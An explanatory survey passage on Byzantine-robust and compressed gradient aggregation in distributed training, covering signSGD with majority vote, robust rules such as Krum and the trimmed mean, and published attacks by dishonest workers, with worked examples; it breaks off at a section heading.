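# Byzantine tolerance of sign-based and compressed gradient aggregation

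## Distributed training, compressed gradients and dishonest workers

Distributed training fits one machine-learning model on many machines at once. Each machine processes its own share of the data, and the machines combine their results at short intervals. This method has made very large models practical, but it has two well-known weaknesses. The machines exchange so much data that the network, rather than the processors, often limits the training speed. Also, a single machine that breaks down or comes under an attacker's control can ruin the shared model.

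Gradient compression shrinks the messages workers send, for instance by keeping only the sign of each number or only a few of the numbers. Byzantine-robust aggregation combines the messages so that a dishonest minority cannot steer the result. Researchers developed the two methods largely separately, and combining them has proved harder than running one after the other.

### One training round

In the usual setup, one server holds the model and n workers hold the data. The model is a list of d numbers, called parameters, and d can reach billions in a large neural network. A loss function measures how badly the model does on the data. Training changes the parameters to reduce the loss.

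A round begins when the server sends the current parameters to every worker. Each worker then computes a gradient on its own data. This is another list of d numbers, one for each parameter, and each number gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. The workers send their gradients to the server, which averages them and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction:

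θ ← θ − γR

Here θ is the parameter vector, R is the combined gradient, and γ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. If R is 7 in some coordinate and γ is 0.1, that parameter falls by 0.7. The server then starts the next round with the new parameters.

A worker usually computes its gradient on a minibatch, a small random sample of its examples, because using all the data in every round would be slow. The minibatch gradient is right on average but noisy. Averaging over b examples divides the standard deviation of the noise by only √b, so many training methods also smooth the noise over time. With momentum, a worker sends a running average m of its gradients instead of its newest gradient g, updating the average each round as m ← βm + (1−β)g. A common setting is β = 0.9, which gives the newest gradient a weight of one tenth.

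These steps make no further progress at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. A stationary point need not be the best possible model, but finding the lowest loss of a neural network is computationally intractable in general. Most theorems in this field therefore show only that the gradient's length, written ‖g‖, will be small after T rounds. The length is the square root of the sum of the gradient's squared coordinates.

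At 32 bits per number, one gradient for a model with a billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes, and every worker sends one each round.

### One worker against an average

Averaging works well when all the workers are honest, but a single dishonest worker can make the average equal any vector it chooses. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) gave a one-line proof in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. To make the average of n vectors equal U, the dishonest worker sends n·U minus the sum of what the other workers have sent. If four honest workers send 1, 2, 2 and 3 in some coordinate, and the fifth wants the average to be −10, it sends −58. The same method works against any weighted sum in which the dishonest worker's weight is not zero.

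The worker has to know the other messages to produce exactly U, but it can sabotage training without knowing them. *signSGD with Majority Vote Is Communication Efficient and Fault Tolerant* (Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) points out that a worker can corrupt the whole model at any time by sending an infinite gradient.

Such a machine is called a Byzantine worker, a term from distributed computing that goes back to a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues. Of the n workers, f are Byzantine, a fraction φ = f/n, and the server is not told which ones. They may send anything, and whoever controls them knows the algorithm, sees the honest workers' messages and can coordinate what the Byzantine workers send. Most real faults are milder (a software bug, a failing chip, a batch of mislabelled data), but a guarantee against the worst case covers them too. The server is assumed to work correctly,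 and f must be less than n/2, because if half the workers lied, no rule could distinguish the honest half from the dishonest half.

Byzantine workers also change the aim of training. Their data may not exist, so the server looks for a stationary point of the honest workers' average loss.

### Robust aggregation rules and the coefficient κ

A robust aggregation rule takes the place of the average in the server's step. Four of them come up again and again:

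- The coordinate-wise median takes, in each coordinate separately, the middle one of the n values.
- The trimmed mean drops the f largest and the f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all n vectors. It treats each vector as a whole and not coordinate by coordinate.
- Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, returns one of the vectors it received: the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to its n−f−2 nearest neighbours. Leaving out the far-away vectors matters, because otherwise colluding workers could drag the centre of the whole group towards a vector of their own.

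To compare such rules, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) defined a robustness coefficient, κ, in *Fixing by Mixing*. A rule has coefficient κ if, for every subset of n−f of the n inputs, the squared distance between the rule's output and the subset's mean is at most κ times the subset's variance, meaning its average squared distance from that mean. The bound must hold for every such subset because the server cannot identify the honest inputs. A smaller κ is better. If the honest workers all send the same vector, their variance is zero and the rule must return exactly that vector.

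No rule can have a κ below f/(n−2f), and the proof shows why lying is hard to detect. In an example with f = 2, ten workers send one number each, eight of them 0 and two of them 1. If the two 1s are lies, the honest workers agree perfectly, so the rule must return 0. If instead two of the 0s are lies and the 1s are honest, the honest mean is 0.25 and the honest variance is 0.1875, but the rule receives the same ten numbers and still returns 0. Its squared error is then 0.0625, which is one third of the variance and matches f/(n−2f) = 2/6.

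With 100 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, the best possible κ is about 0.06. Allouah and colleagues proved bounds of about 0.35 for the trimmed mean, 4.5 for both medians and 6.3 for a slightly modified version of Krum. The gap between the trimmed mean and the others is not just an artefact of the proofs. Suppose 50 honest workers send −1, another 50 send 1, and one Byzantine worker sends 1. The honest mean is 0 and the honest variance is 1, but the median is 1, so κ is at least 1 even with only one Byzantine worker in 101. Krum and the geometric median fail on the same example. *Fixing by Mixing* reduces κ to the order of f/n for all four rules by replacing each vector with the average of its n−f nearest vectors before applying the rule.

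### Honest workers who disagree

The variance that κ multiplies has two ordinary sources, minibatch noise and differences between the workers' data. If one hospital sees mostly children and another mostly the elderly, for example, their gradients would differ even if each used all its data. The usual measure of this second source is ζ², an upper bound on the average squared distance between the honest workers' full gradients and the mean of those gradients.

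Momentum reduces minibatch noise but not data disagreement. In the analysis by Allouah and colleagues, it multiplies the part of the variance that comes from minibatch noise by (1−β)/(1+β), which is about 1/19 at β = 0.9. Data disagreement is the same in every round, so it does not average out.

It therefore adds a term to the guarantee that longer training cannot remove. When workers use full gradients and the server uses a rule with coefficient κ, the squared length of the final gradient is at most 4κζ² plus a term that falls off as 1/T. The 4κζ² that remains is called an error floor. A better algorithm could lower the floor but not remove it, since for any algorithm there are cases in which the squared length of the gradient stays at or above a quarter of ζ²·f/(n−2f). The argument is the same as for the eight 0s and two 1s, with data sets in place of numbers. The server cannot distinguish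 a dishonest worker from an honest one with unusual data. If all the honest workers draw on the same data, ζ² is zero and so is the floor.

### Compressors

A compressor turns a gradient into a shorter message, which the server uses to reconstruct an approximation of the gradient. Researchers classify compressors by the kind of error they introduce.

An unbiased compressor is random, and its output equals the gradient on average. Its expected squared error is at most ω‖g‖², where g is the gradient and ω is a constant of the compressor that can be far larger than 1. *Variance Reduction Is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers* (Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues, 2022) uses this definition. The output of a biased, or contractive, compressor need not equal the gradient on average, but its squared error is at most (1−ρ)‖g‖² for some ρ between 0 and 1. The output is therefore always closer to the gradient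 than zero is, and a larger ρ means a better approximation.

To see the difference, suppose the gradient is g = (7, −5, 4, −3, 1). The squares of its coordinates add up to 100, so its length is 10.

| Compressor | What the server rebuilds | Squared error (‖g‖² = 100) | Right on average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | (1, −1, 1, −1, 1) | 65 | no |
| Sign, scaled by the mean size | (4, −4, 4, −4, 4) | 20 | no |
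| Top-2 | (7, −5, 0, 0, 0) | 26 | no |
| Rand-2 | for example (0, −12.5, 0, 0, 2.5) | 150 on average | yes |
| Random quantization | for example (10, −10, 0, 0, 0) | 100 on average | yes |

Sign compression sends one bit per coordinate, 1/32 of the full message. It discards the magnitudes, so a gradient a thousand times shorter would produce the same message, with an error much larger than the gradient itself. Plain sign compression is therefore not contractive. It becomes contractive if the worker also sends one extra number, the mean absolute value of the coordinates, which is 4 here.

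Top-k sends the k coordinates largest in magnitude, along with their positions. The dropped coordinates are the smallest, so their mean square is at most the mean square of all d coordinates. The squared error is therefore at most (1−k/d)‖g‖², which gives ρ = k/d. In the example, where k = 2 and d = 5, the bound is 60 and the actual error is 26.

Rand-k sends k coordinates chosen at random, and the server multiplies them by d/k to make up for the missing ones. For a single coordinate x, the server's value is (d/k)x with probability k/d and 0 otherwise. Its mean is x and its mean square is (k/d)·(d/k)²x² = (d/k)x², so its variance is (d/k−1)x². Summing over all coordinates gives an expected squared error of exactly (d/k−1)‖g‖², so ω = d/k − 1. This is 1.5 in the example and 99 when a worker sends one coordinate in a hundred.

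Random quantization keeps every coordinate but rounds it at random to one of a few levels. *QSGD* (2016), by Dan Alistarh and colleagues, introduced the standard scheme. In its coarsest form, the worker sends the gradient's length, 10, at full precision and rounds each coordinate to 0 or plus or minus 10. The 7 becomes 10 with probability 0.7 and the −5 becomes −10 with probability 0.5, so each coordinate is correct on average. In this form, ω is at most √d − 1. Using more levels reduces the error but requires more bits.

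Top-2 has the lower error in the table, but Rand-2 is unbiased, which becomes an advantage only when many messages are averaged. If 100 honest workers hold this same gradient and each applies Rand-2 independently, the errors partly cancel and the average has an expected squared error of 1.5. If all 100 apply Top-2, they send the same message and the error stays at 26. Workers that use biased compressors therefore often use error feedback as well, keeping what compression dropped and adding it to a later message.

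### Attacks that recur in experiments

Experiments can test only some attacks, whereas a theorem covers every possible one. Most experiments on compressed and robust training draw from the same four attacks.

Sign flipping is the crudest attack. The Byzantine workers reverse the sign of either their own gradient or the honest mean, and send the result to increase the loss. In label flipping, the workers follow the algorithm but use wrong labels, so they send real gradients for the wrong task. For example, they may relabel each handwritten digit l as 9−l.

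Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, introduced inner product manipulation. They observed that earlier defences guaranteed only that the combined vector would lie within some distance of the true gradient. Training also requires the two vectors to point in broadly the same direction, meaning that their inner product (the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products) is not negative. Near the end of training the true gradient is short, so a vector can be close to it and still point the wrong way. In their example, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median of all five values is −0.1. In the usual version of the attack, all Byzantine workers send the honest mean multiplied by a small negative number. This works especially well against Krum, because the identical vectors are at distance zero from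 one another and close to the honest ones, so one of them can easily get the best score.

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) introduced an attack of the same name, in which the Byzantine workers send the honest mean shifted, in every coordinate, by a small multiple z of the honest workers' standard deviation. The attacker chooses z based on the number of honest and Byzantine workers. With 50 workers, 24 of them Byzantine, the attacker needs two honest workers whose values are further from the mean than its own, in the same direction, to form a majority of 26. If the honest values follow a bell curve, z = 1.75 will probably leave at least two that far out, and the attacker's value becomes the median. No single message looks odd, and the attacker does not need to see the honest messages, since it can estimate the mean and standard deviation from the data of the workers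 it controls. With a fifth of the workers corrupt, the attack degraded the accuracy of an image classifier by 50%.

Allouah and colleagues ran all four attacks against the four rules without compression. They trained a digit classifier on 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, with very unequal data. Without any attack it reached 98% accuracy, and guessing would give about 10%. These are the best accuracies, in percent, that each rule reached under each attack:

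| Rule | Sign flipping | Label flipping | Inner product manipulation | A little is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 51 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 28 | 33 | 19 | 69 |
| Trimmed mean | 27 | 37 | 70 | 76 |
| Geometric median | 58 | 94 | 66 | 92 |

No attack is the worst for every rule. The trimmed mean stays fairly accurate against the two subtle attacks but fails under the crudest one, while Krum does the reverse. Surviving one or two attacks in an experiment is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust. The trimmed mean has the best κ of the four rules, yet its accuracy falls to 27%, so a good worst-case coefficient does not guarantee good accuracy when the workers' data differ this much. Averaging each vector with its neighbours before aggregation raised every rule's lowest accuracy, over these four attacks and a fifth, to between 70% and 79%.

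### What compression could change

All of these attacks were designed for workers that send full gradients. Compression changes what a worker can send, and it is not clear in advance whether this helps the attackers or the defenders.

Compression may limit the damage a dishonest worker can do. A worker that may send only signs cannot send an arbitrarily large value. If the server takes a majority vote in each coordinate, each worker has one vote per coordinate. Bernstein and colleagues proved that training by such a vote converges with almost half the workers hostile, provided that they are blind attackers, who must choose how to distort their gradients before seeing them. Rand-k limits workers less. Gorbunov and colleagues note that the server can detect and ban a worker that sends more than k coordinates, but the worker can still send any values in those k coordinates.

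Compression noise can make it easier for a Byzantine worker to pass as honest, because it makes honest workers' gradients look different from one another. Under Rand-2, two honest workers with the same gradient g = (7, −5, 4, −3, 1) may appear to the server as (17.5, 0, 10, 0, 0) and (0, −12.5, 0, 0, 2.5). *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (Gupta, Honsell and colleagues, 2026) reports that simply adding compression to a robust rule can severely weaken its protection.

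## 2018–2019: majority voting on gradient signs and the claim of tolerating half the workers

Majority voting on gradient signs uses one operation for both compression and defence. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *signSGD* as a way to save bandwidth. Later that year, in *signSGD with Majority Vote Is Communication Efficient and Fault Tolerant*, Bernstein and colleagues argued that it also protects training and is robust "when up to 50% of workers behave adversarially", although their proof covers only blind attackers.

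### How the vote works

Every worker keeps its own copy of the model, and all the copies start out identical. A round of Signum, the version with momentum, has five steps:

1. Each worker computes a minibatch gradient g.
2. It updates its momentum m with g, using the weight β.
3. It sends the server the sign of each coordinate of m, which takes one bit per coordinate.
4. The server adds up the signs in each coordinate, counting them as +1 or −1, and sends the sign of each total back to every worker. This also takes one bit per coordinate.
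5. Each worker moves every parameter by the learning rate γ, in the direction opposite to the winning sign.

Setting β = 0 removes the momentum and gives signSGD. The full algorithm also has weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly in each round. Bernstein and colleagues suggest γ = 0.0001 and β = 0.9 as starting values. With this γ, every parameter moves by exactly 0.0001 per round, apart from weight decay, regardless of the size of its gradient.

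Suppose five workers compute gradients of 0.3, 0.1, −0.2, 0.4 and −9 for one parameter. The vote is three to two for a positive sign, so the parameter falls by 0.0001. The average gradient is −1.68, so ordinary training would have raised the parameter.

With n workers and d parameters, a round takes 2*nd* bits in total, compared with 64*nd* at full precision. For a model with a billion parameters, each worker sends and receives 125 megabytes instead of 4 gigabytes. Many other compression schemes save less on the data sent back to workers, because the sum of the workers' short messages needs more bits than each message. If seven workers each send −1, 0 or 1, their sum can take 15 values. The workshop abstract *Compression by the signs* (2018) therefore presented signSGD with majority vote as the first scheme to reach one bit in both directions with a meaningful convergence guarantee.

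Sending a single bit per coordinate also limits each worker to one vote per coordinate, because multiplying a gradient by a million leaves the message unchanged. With an odd number of workers, one worker can change the outcome in a coordinate only if the others are evenly split.

With an odd number of workers, the majority vote returns the sign of the coordinate-wise median, because the median is positive exactly when more than half of the values are positive. Like the median, the vote ignores huge values. Both also have trouble when honest workers' data differ, which can make sign voting fail even without an attacker.

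### When more voters make the result worse

In each coordinate, the workers' votes are noisy readings of one bit, the sign of the true gradient. If 27 independent workers each have the right sign with probability p = 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.86. If p is 0.4, that probability falls to 0.14. Adding workers makes the majority more reliable only if p is above one half.

A gradient can be right on average and still have the wrong sign most of the time. In an example from both papers, a gradient coordinate is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. Its mean is 4.1, so the true sign is positive, but a worker that samples one value votes negative 90% of the time. With seven workers, the majority vote is wrong 99.7% of the time. Averaging the values would work because the rare 50s outweigh the −1s, but taking only the signs discards the values' sizes.

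Larger minibatches fix this example. If each worker averages seven values before taking the sign, a single 50 is enough to make the average positive. The probability of drawing at least one 50 is 0.52, so the vote favours the correct sign.

To rule out such cases, Bernstein and colleagues make four assumptions:

- The loss cannot fall below some value F*.
- The loss curves by at most a constant Lᵢ along each coordinate i, so that a short step changes it roughly as the gradient predicts.
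- Each worker's gradient is right on average, with independent noise whose standard deviation in coordinate i is at most σᵢ.
- The noise in each coordinate is unimodal and symmetric, meaning that its distribution has a single peak and the same shape on both sides of its mean.

Assumptions like the first three are common in this field, although the third also requires all the honest workers to estimate the same gradient. The assumption about the shape of the noise is unusual. The argument for it is the central limit theorem, by which averages over many examples tend towards a bell curve. As evidence, Bernstein and colleagues plotted the noise for three randomly chosen parameters of ResNet-18, an image classifier, at three points early in training with minibatches of 128. All the distributions were close to symmetric with a single peak. The earlier paper has similar plots from later in training,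 including some for a larger classifier. The plots cover only a few parameters out of millions, but they make the assumption plausible for image classifiers with minibatches of this size.

### How often a worker has the wrong sign

The probability of a wrong sign depends on the signal-to-noise ratio S, the size of the true gradient coordinate divided by the standard deviation of its noise. The proof uses an inequality that Carl Friedrich Gauss published in 1823. For a distribution with a single peak at its mean and standard deviation σ, the probability of landing more than k away from the mean is at most

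- 4σ²/(9k²) if k/σ is above 2/√3, which is about 1.15,
- 1 − k/(√3σ) otherwise.

Suppose the true gradient is negative. A worker gets the sign wrong only if the noise raises the value by at least the gradient's size, |g|. Because the noise is symmetric, this happens half as often as a deviation of that size in either direction. Setting k = |g| and halving Gauss's bound gives

- P(wrong sign) ≤ 2/(9S²) if S is above 2/√3,
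- P(wrong sign) ≤ 1/2 − S/(2√3) otherwise.

The two formulas meet at S = 2/√3, where both give 1/6. Below that point, the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because uniform noise reaches it exactly. At S = 0.1 the bound is 0.47, and the actual error probability for Gaussian noise is 0.46. A worker's sign is then only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, but that is enough for a majority vote.

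The example with 50 and −1 shows that the formula can fail when the assumption doesn't hold. The signal-to-noise ratio there is 0.27, for which the formula would allow a wrong sign at most 42% of the time, but the sign is actually wrong 90% of the time.

Low ratios are normal in practice. Bernstein and colleagues measured S for every parameter of ResNet-18 at the start of each pass through the training data, again with minibatches of 128. By about the 40th pass, all the ratios had fallen below 2/√3, and they stayed there for the rest of training.

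Even so, signSGD on one machine converges with a minibatch of a single example. Its bound falls as the inverse square root of the number of examples, the same rate as ordinary training. When S is low in a coordinate, steps in the wrong direction nearly cancel steps in the right direction, so the expected progress there is proportional to g²/σ rather than |g|.

### The theorem about hostile workers

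The fault-tolerance theorem assumes that the attackers are "blind multiplicative" adversaries. Such a worker computes an honest minibatch gradient, multiplies each coordinate by a number it has chosen in advance, and sends the signs of the results. It can therefore enlarge its gradient, randomise the signs or reverse them all.

The theorem concerns signSGD without momentum or weight decay, run for T rounds. The learning rate is γ = √((F₀−F*)/(‖L‖₁T)), where F₀ is the loss at the start and ‖·‖₁ stands for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. Each worker uses a minibatch of b = T examples, so it processes N = T² examples in all. If a fraction φ < 1/2 of the n workers are blind attackers, then

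[average over rounds of E‖g‖₁]² ≤ (4/√N) · [‖σ‖₁/((1−2φ)√n) + √(‖L‖₁(F₀−F*))]²

Here g is the true gradient and E means the expected value. The right-hand side goes to zero as N grows, so training approaches a stationary point. The attackers affect the bound only through the factor 1/(1−2φ), which multiplies the noise term.

The proof first shows that the worst a blind attacker can do is reverse every sign. Enlarging the gradient does not change its signs, so the attacker can only choose whether to reverse each one. Each sign is correct with probability p, which is at least one half, and reversing it changes that probability to 1−p, which is at most one half.

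The rest is a matter of counting votes. The (1−φ)n honest workers are right with probability p and the φn attackers with probability 1−p, so the expected number of correct votes is

n/2 + (1−2φ)n(p − 1/2)

On average, each attacker cancels one honest worker. The vote can fail only if the number of correct votes falls short of this expected value by at least (1−2φ)n(p − 1/2). Cantelli's inequality, which limits the probability of a shortfall using only the mean and the variance, combines with the bound on p to give

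P(vote wrong) ≤ 1/((1−2φ)√n·S)

The condition φ < 1/2 makes the theorem sound stronger than it is near that limit. The noise term is the same as for n(1−2φ)² honest workers with no attackers, so for 100 workers the effect is as follows:

| Attackers among 100 workers | Factor on the noise term | Honest workers with the same noise term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 36 |
| 40 | 5 | 4 |
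| 45 | 10 | 1 |
| 49 | 50 | 0.04 |

With 45 attackers, the noise term is no smaller than for an honest worker training alone. Larger minibatches can cancel the attackers' effect on this term, but with 40 attackers every worker would need 25 times as many examples per round.

A second limitation is that the minibatch must grow with the planned length of training. A wrong vote in a coordinate reduces progress in proportion to |g|, and the bound on how often this happens is proportional to σ/|g|. The two factors of |g| cancel, so the possible loss per step does not shrink as the gradient does. The proof shrinks this loss by using larger minibatches to reduce the noise. A run of 10,000 rounds would need 10,000 examples per worker in each round, or 100 million per worker in total. Bernstein and colleagues expected that the result could be extended to small minibatches but left this to future work.

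### Which faults the theorem leaves out

Bernstein and colleagues write that their adversarial model is "not the most general" and offer it as a model of network faults. In the proof, they explain that blindness matters because attackers who could see the gradients and cooperate might control the vote. Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025), in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, also note that the earlier guarantee did not cover omniscient or colluding attackers.

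Some ordinary faults also fall outside the model. For example, a broken machine might send +1 in every coordinate in every round. No multiplier chosen in advance could produce this message, because it would have to match the signs of a gradient that the worker has not yet seen. Suppose three of seven machines break in this way and p is 0.6 for the other four. Where the true sign is negative, the vote is correct only if all four working machines are correct, which has probability 0.13. If three blind attackers reversed their signs instead, the probability would be 0.53. The broken machines help where the true sign is positive, but in the other coordinates the parameters would move the wrong way in most rounds. Label flipping is also outside the model, because its gradients are computed from different labels and not by multiplying the correct gradient.

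### The robustness experiments

The smallest experiment used a quadratic loss with 1,000 parameters and 27 workers, some of them adversarial. Bernstein and colleagues added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to every gradient coordinate. This noise satisfies the theorem's noise assumption by design, so the experiment can illustrate the theorem without showing whether real training meets its conditions.

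The main experiment trained ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It used seven cloud machines with one graphics processor each. Up to three of them, or 43%, computed their signs correctly and then sent the opposite signs. Every run used the settings that worked best without attackers, with weight decay switched off. The network still learned with three attackers, although training became slightly unstable. Lowering the learning rate for that case made training stable.

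With three attackers among seven workers, the theorem's bound on the probability of a wrong vote is about 2.6/S, which is below 1, and therefore informative, only when S is above 2.6. The ratios measured on ResNet-18 were below 1.15 for most of training. If those for ResNet-50 were similar, voting worked in the experiment under conditions where the theorem gives no guarantee. The runs also used momentum, which the theorem does not cover.

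Reversing signs is also the worst attack available to a blind attacker, so this was a reasonable test of the class of attackers in the theorem. But those attackers do unusually little harm when signal-to-noise ratios are low. If an honest sign is right 54% of the time, a reversed one is still right 46% of the time, which is hardly worse than a random vote. An attacker that knew the true sign could be wrong every time. The result with 43% of the machines reversing their signs is therefore weak evidence of what the same number of informed attackers could do.

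Seven machines also allow only three levels of attack below one half (14%, 29% and 43%), so the experiments could not test the range between 43% and 50%, where the theorem's noise term grows fastest. Successful training at 43% also does not show that the additional machines were useful. If p is 0.6, a vote among seven honest workers is right 71% of the time. If three of them reverse their signs, this falls to 53%, below the 60% that one honest worker would achieve alone.

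### The comparison with Multi-Krum

Bernstein and colleagues also compared the vote with Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several of the best-scoring vectors instead of returning only one. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, with seven workers and minibatches of 64. Some attackers multiplied their gradients by −10, while others multiplied them by 10 and randomised the signs.

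Multi-Krum takes the expected number of attackers, f, as an input and requires 2f + 2 < n, where n is the number of workers. With seven workers, f can be at most 2. When there were more than two attackers, Multi-Krum failed catastrophically, while the accuracy of majority voting declined more gradually.

Multi-Krum's averaging explains much of the difference. In its usual form, it averages n−f vectors, which is five here. If three of the seven workers are attackers, at least one of those five vectors must come from an attacker. Averaging four honest gradients with one multiplied by −10 gives −1.2 times the honest gradient, so the model moves in the wrong direction. Majority voting uses only the sign of each gradient component, so the factor of 10 has no effect.

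The comparison shows that majority voting has a practical advantage, since it does not need an estimate of f, but not that it is the stronger defence in general. Three attackers were more than Multi-Krum was set to handle, and the experiment did not include the coordinate-wise median, which also works with three attackers among seven and ignores extreme values. Multi-Krum was also not a theoretically secure benchmark at the time. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) describe their proof that it is a robust aggregation rule as the first.

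### Thirty-two times fewer bits, a quarter less time

Bernstein and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet without attackers, using 7 to 15 machines. They compared majority voting with ordinary training that used NCCL, Nvidia's highly optimised communication library. Voting used 32 times fewer bits per round but reduced total training time by only about 25%.

Part of the gap arose because communication, including compression, was often about four times faster than with NCCL, not 32 times. Packing and unpacking the signs took time, and using a single machine as the server for all the others created a bottleneck.

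The remaining time went into computing gradients, which compression does not speed up. If communication became four times faster and total time fell by a quarter, communication must have taken about a third of the original time, assuming the machines did not compute and communicate at the same time. Even a perfect 32-fold speed-up in communication would have saved only 32% of the total time.

A comparison with *QSGD* supports the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10 with three machines, the version of QSGD that its inventors used in their experiments converged about as well as majority voting and compressed the gradients about five times further. The extra compression saved little time because computing the gradients took much longer than sending them. The version covered by QSGD's theory converged very poorly when the server also compressed its replies.

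Voting saved time, but it left ResNet-50 with slightly lower accuracy on test images than ordinary training did. In the earlier paper, Bernstein and colleagues had found a gap of about 2% between Signum and well-tuned ordinary training on ImageNet, although Signum did about as well as Adam, a popular training algorithm that also adjusts for the size of each gradient coordinate. They suggested that better regularisation, such as an alternative to weight decay, might close the gap.

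Bernstein and colleagues trained a language model on Wikipedia text using three larger machines. Each pass through the data was about three times faster with voting than with full-precision Adam, but the model learned less from each pass, so the two methods had reached similar results after two hours.

Later tests suggest that a 25% saving is far from guaranteed. *On the Utility of Gradient Compression in Distributed Training Systems* (2022) compared compression methods with well-optimised ordinary training in more than 200 realistic setups, and found compression faster in only six under typical data-centre conditions. One reason is that modern training software sends finished parts of the gradient while the machine computes the rest, so compression has less waiting time to remove. Han, Vargaftik and colleagues likewise found in *Beyond Throughput and Compression Ratios* that many compression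 schemes fail to speed up training while preserving accuracy.

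## 2019–2026: failures of sign voting without any attacker, and the repairs

The convergence proof for majority voting assumes that all honest workers estimate the same gradient, with symmetric, single-peaked noise. Outside those conditions, voting can fail even when every worker is honest. Researchers have described simple failures of this kind since 2019 and proposed several repairs. Most of the repairs let gradient size influence the result again, and each sacrifices some speed, accuracy or tolerance of attackers.

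### A vote follows the median instead of the mean

In *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) attributed one kind of failure to the vote following the coordinate-wise median of the gradients rather than their mean. If three honest workers have gradients of −1, −1 and 10 in some coordinate, the mean is 8/3, so the parameter should fall. But the median is −1, so the vote is negative and the parameter rises. If the gradients differ because of minibatch noise, later rounds may correct the mistake, but if they differ because the workers hold different data, the vote can repeat it in every round.

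Chen and colleagues give an example without noise. Three workers have the losses (x−1)²/2, (x−2)²/2 and (x−10)²/2, and the average loss is lowest at x = 13/3. Below x = 2, at least two of the three gradients are negative, so the vote raises x. Above 2, at least two are positive, so the vote lowers it. Training settles at 2, the median of the three workers' minima, where the gradient of the average loss is still −7/3. Moving the third worker's minimum from 10 to 100 would not change this point. The median protects against Byzantine workers by discarding extreme values, but here the extreme value comes from an honest worker.

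In general, their bound on the average gradient contains a term that is proportional to the gap between the expected median and the mean and does not shrink with longer training. They also constructed a case in which the final gradient is at least as large as the gap, so the term is not just an artefact of the proof. Disagreement between workers' data therefore gives voting an error floor even when f = 0. A rule with the best possible κ, f/(n−2f), would have no floor in that case.

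Chen and colleagues trained a digit classifier on workers that each held data for only one or two of the ten digits. With full gradients, sign voting got stuck and accuracy stayed very poor.

### Directions that signs cannot express

Sign descent can also fail on a single machine. The simplest counterexample from Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, works like the earlier one with 50 and −1, so larger minibatches would fix it. Their second counterexample uses full gradients, so no minibatch size can help. The loss is

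ε|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|, with ε between 0 and 1,

and its minimum is at (0, 0). Take ε = 0.4 and start at (1.5, 0.5). The gradient is (1.4, −0.6) and its sign is (1, −1). Every step then moves the two parameters by equal amounts in opposite directions, so their sum stays at 2 and the loss cannot fall below 0.8, whatever the learning rate.

This loss has kinks, but the same failure occurs on a smooth least-squares problem with two training examples when each minibatch contains one example. At (1, 1), with ε = 0.1, the two possible minibatch gradients are (0.44, −0.36) and (−0.36, 0.44). Their average is (0.04, 0.04), so both parameters should fall. Their signs are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so sign updates never change the sum of the parameters. The noise is symmetric but has two peaks, so the example does not contradict the convergence theorem for voting.

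Karimireddy and colleagues' repair is error feedback, which adds the dropped remainder to the next step, with scaled signs as the compressor. In the example with ε = 0.4 and a learning rate of 0.1, the first three rounds are:

| Round | Step before compression | Step sent | Remainder kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.14, −0.06) | (0.10, −0.10) | (0.04, 0.04) |
| 2 | (0.18, −0.02) | (0.10, −0.10) | (0.08, 0.08) |
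| 3 | (0.22, 0.02) | (0.12, 0.12) | (0.10, −0.10) |

The direction that the signs left out builds up in the remainder until it changes a sign. After three rounds, the sum of the parameters has fallen by 0.24, the same amount as in three uncompressed steps.

For any contractive compressor, error feedback converges at the same rate as ordinary training, with the squared gradient falling as 1/√T. Compression adds a term proportional to (1−ρ)/(ρ²T), which becomes negligible after roughly 1/ρ² rounds. Compression therefore barely slows convergence, but each worker must store d extra numbers, and its message now includes a magnitude. A Byzantine worker can send any magnitude, so a server that averages these messages loses the protection of one vote per worker.

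### Adding noise before the vote

Chen and colleagues' repair keeps the one-bit messages. Each worker adds random noise with standard deviation b to every coordinate before taking the sign. A worker with a gradient of 10 then votes positive more reliably than a worker with a gradient of −1 votes negative, so magnitudes affect the result through the probabilities. With Gaussian noise, the three gradients −1, −1 and 10 give the following results:

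| Noise b | Probability of a (correct) positive vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 100 | 52% |

The vote is wrong most of the time if the noise is too small and nearly random if it is too large. Chen and colleagues proved that the gap between the expected median and the mean shrinks in proportion to 1/b, where b is the scale of the noise.

The added noise slows training. To remove the floor, b has to grow as T^(1/4), where T is the planned number of rounds, and the bound on the squared gradient then falls only as 1/T^(1/4). Halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with 4 times in ordinary training. Ordinary minibatches may already provide some of the noise. In the digit experiment, minibatches of 128 also allowed training to progress again, which may help explain why sign voting sometimes works on unequal data despite the counterexamples.

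Noise also weakens the defence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it gradually turns the median back into a mean, and they advise using little or none when the workers' data are similar. They did not measure the loss of robustness. With signs, an attacker still has only one vote, but noise makes the honest votes more random without affecting the attacker's.

### Random signs that depend on magnitude

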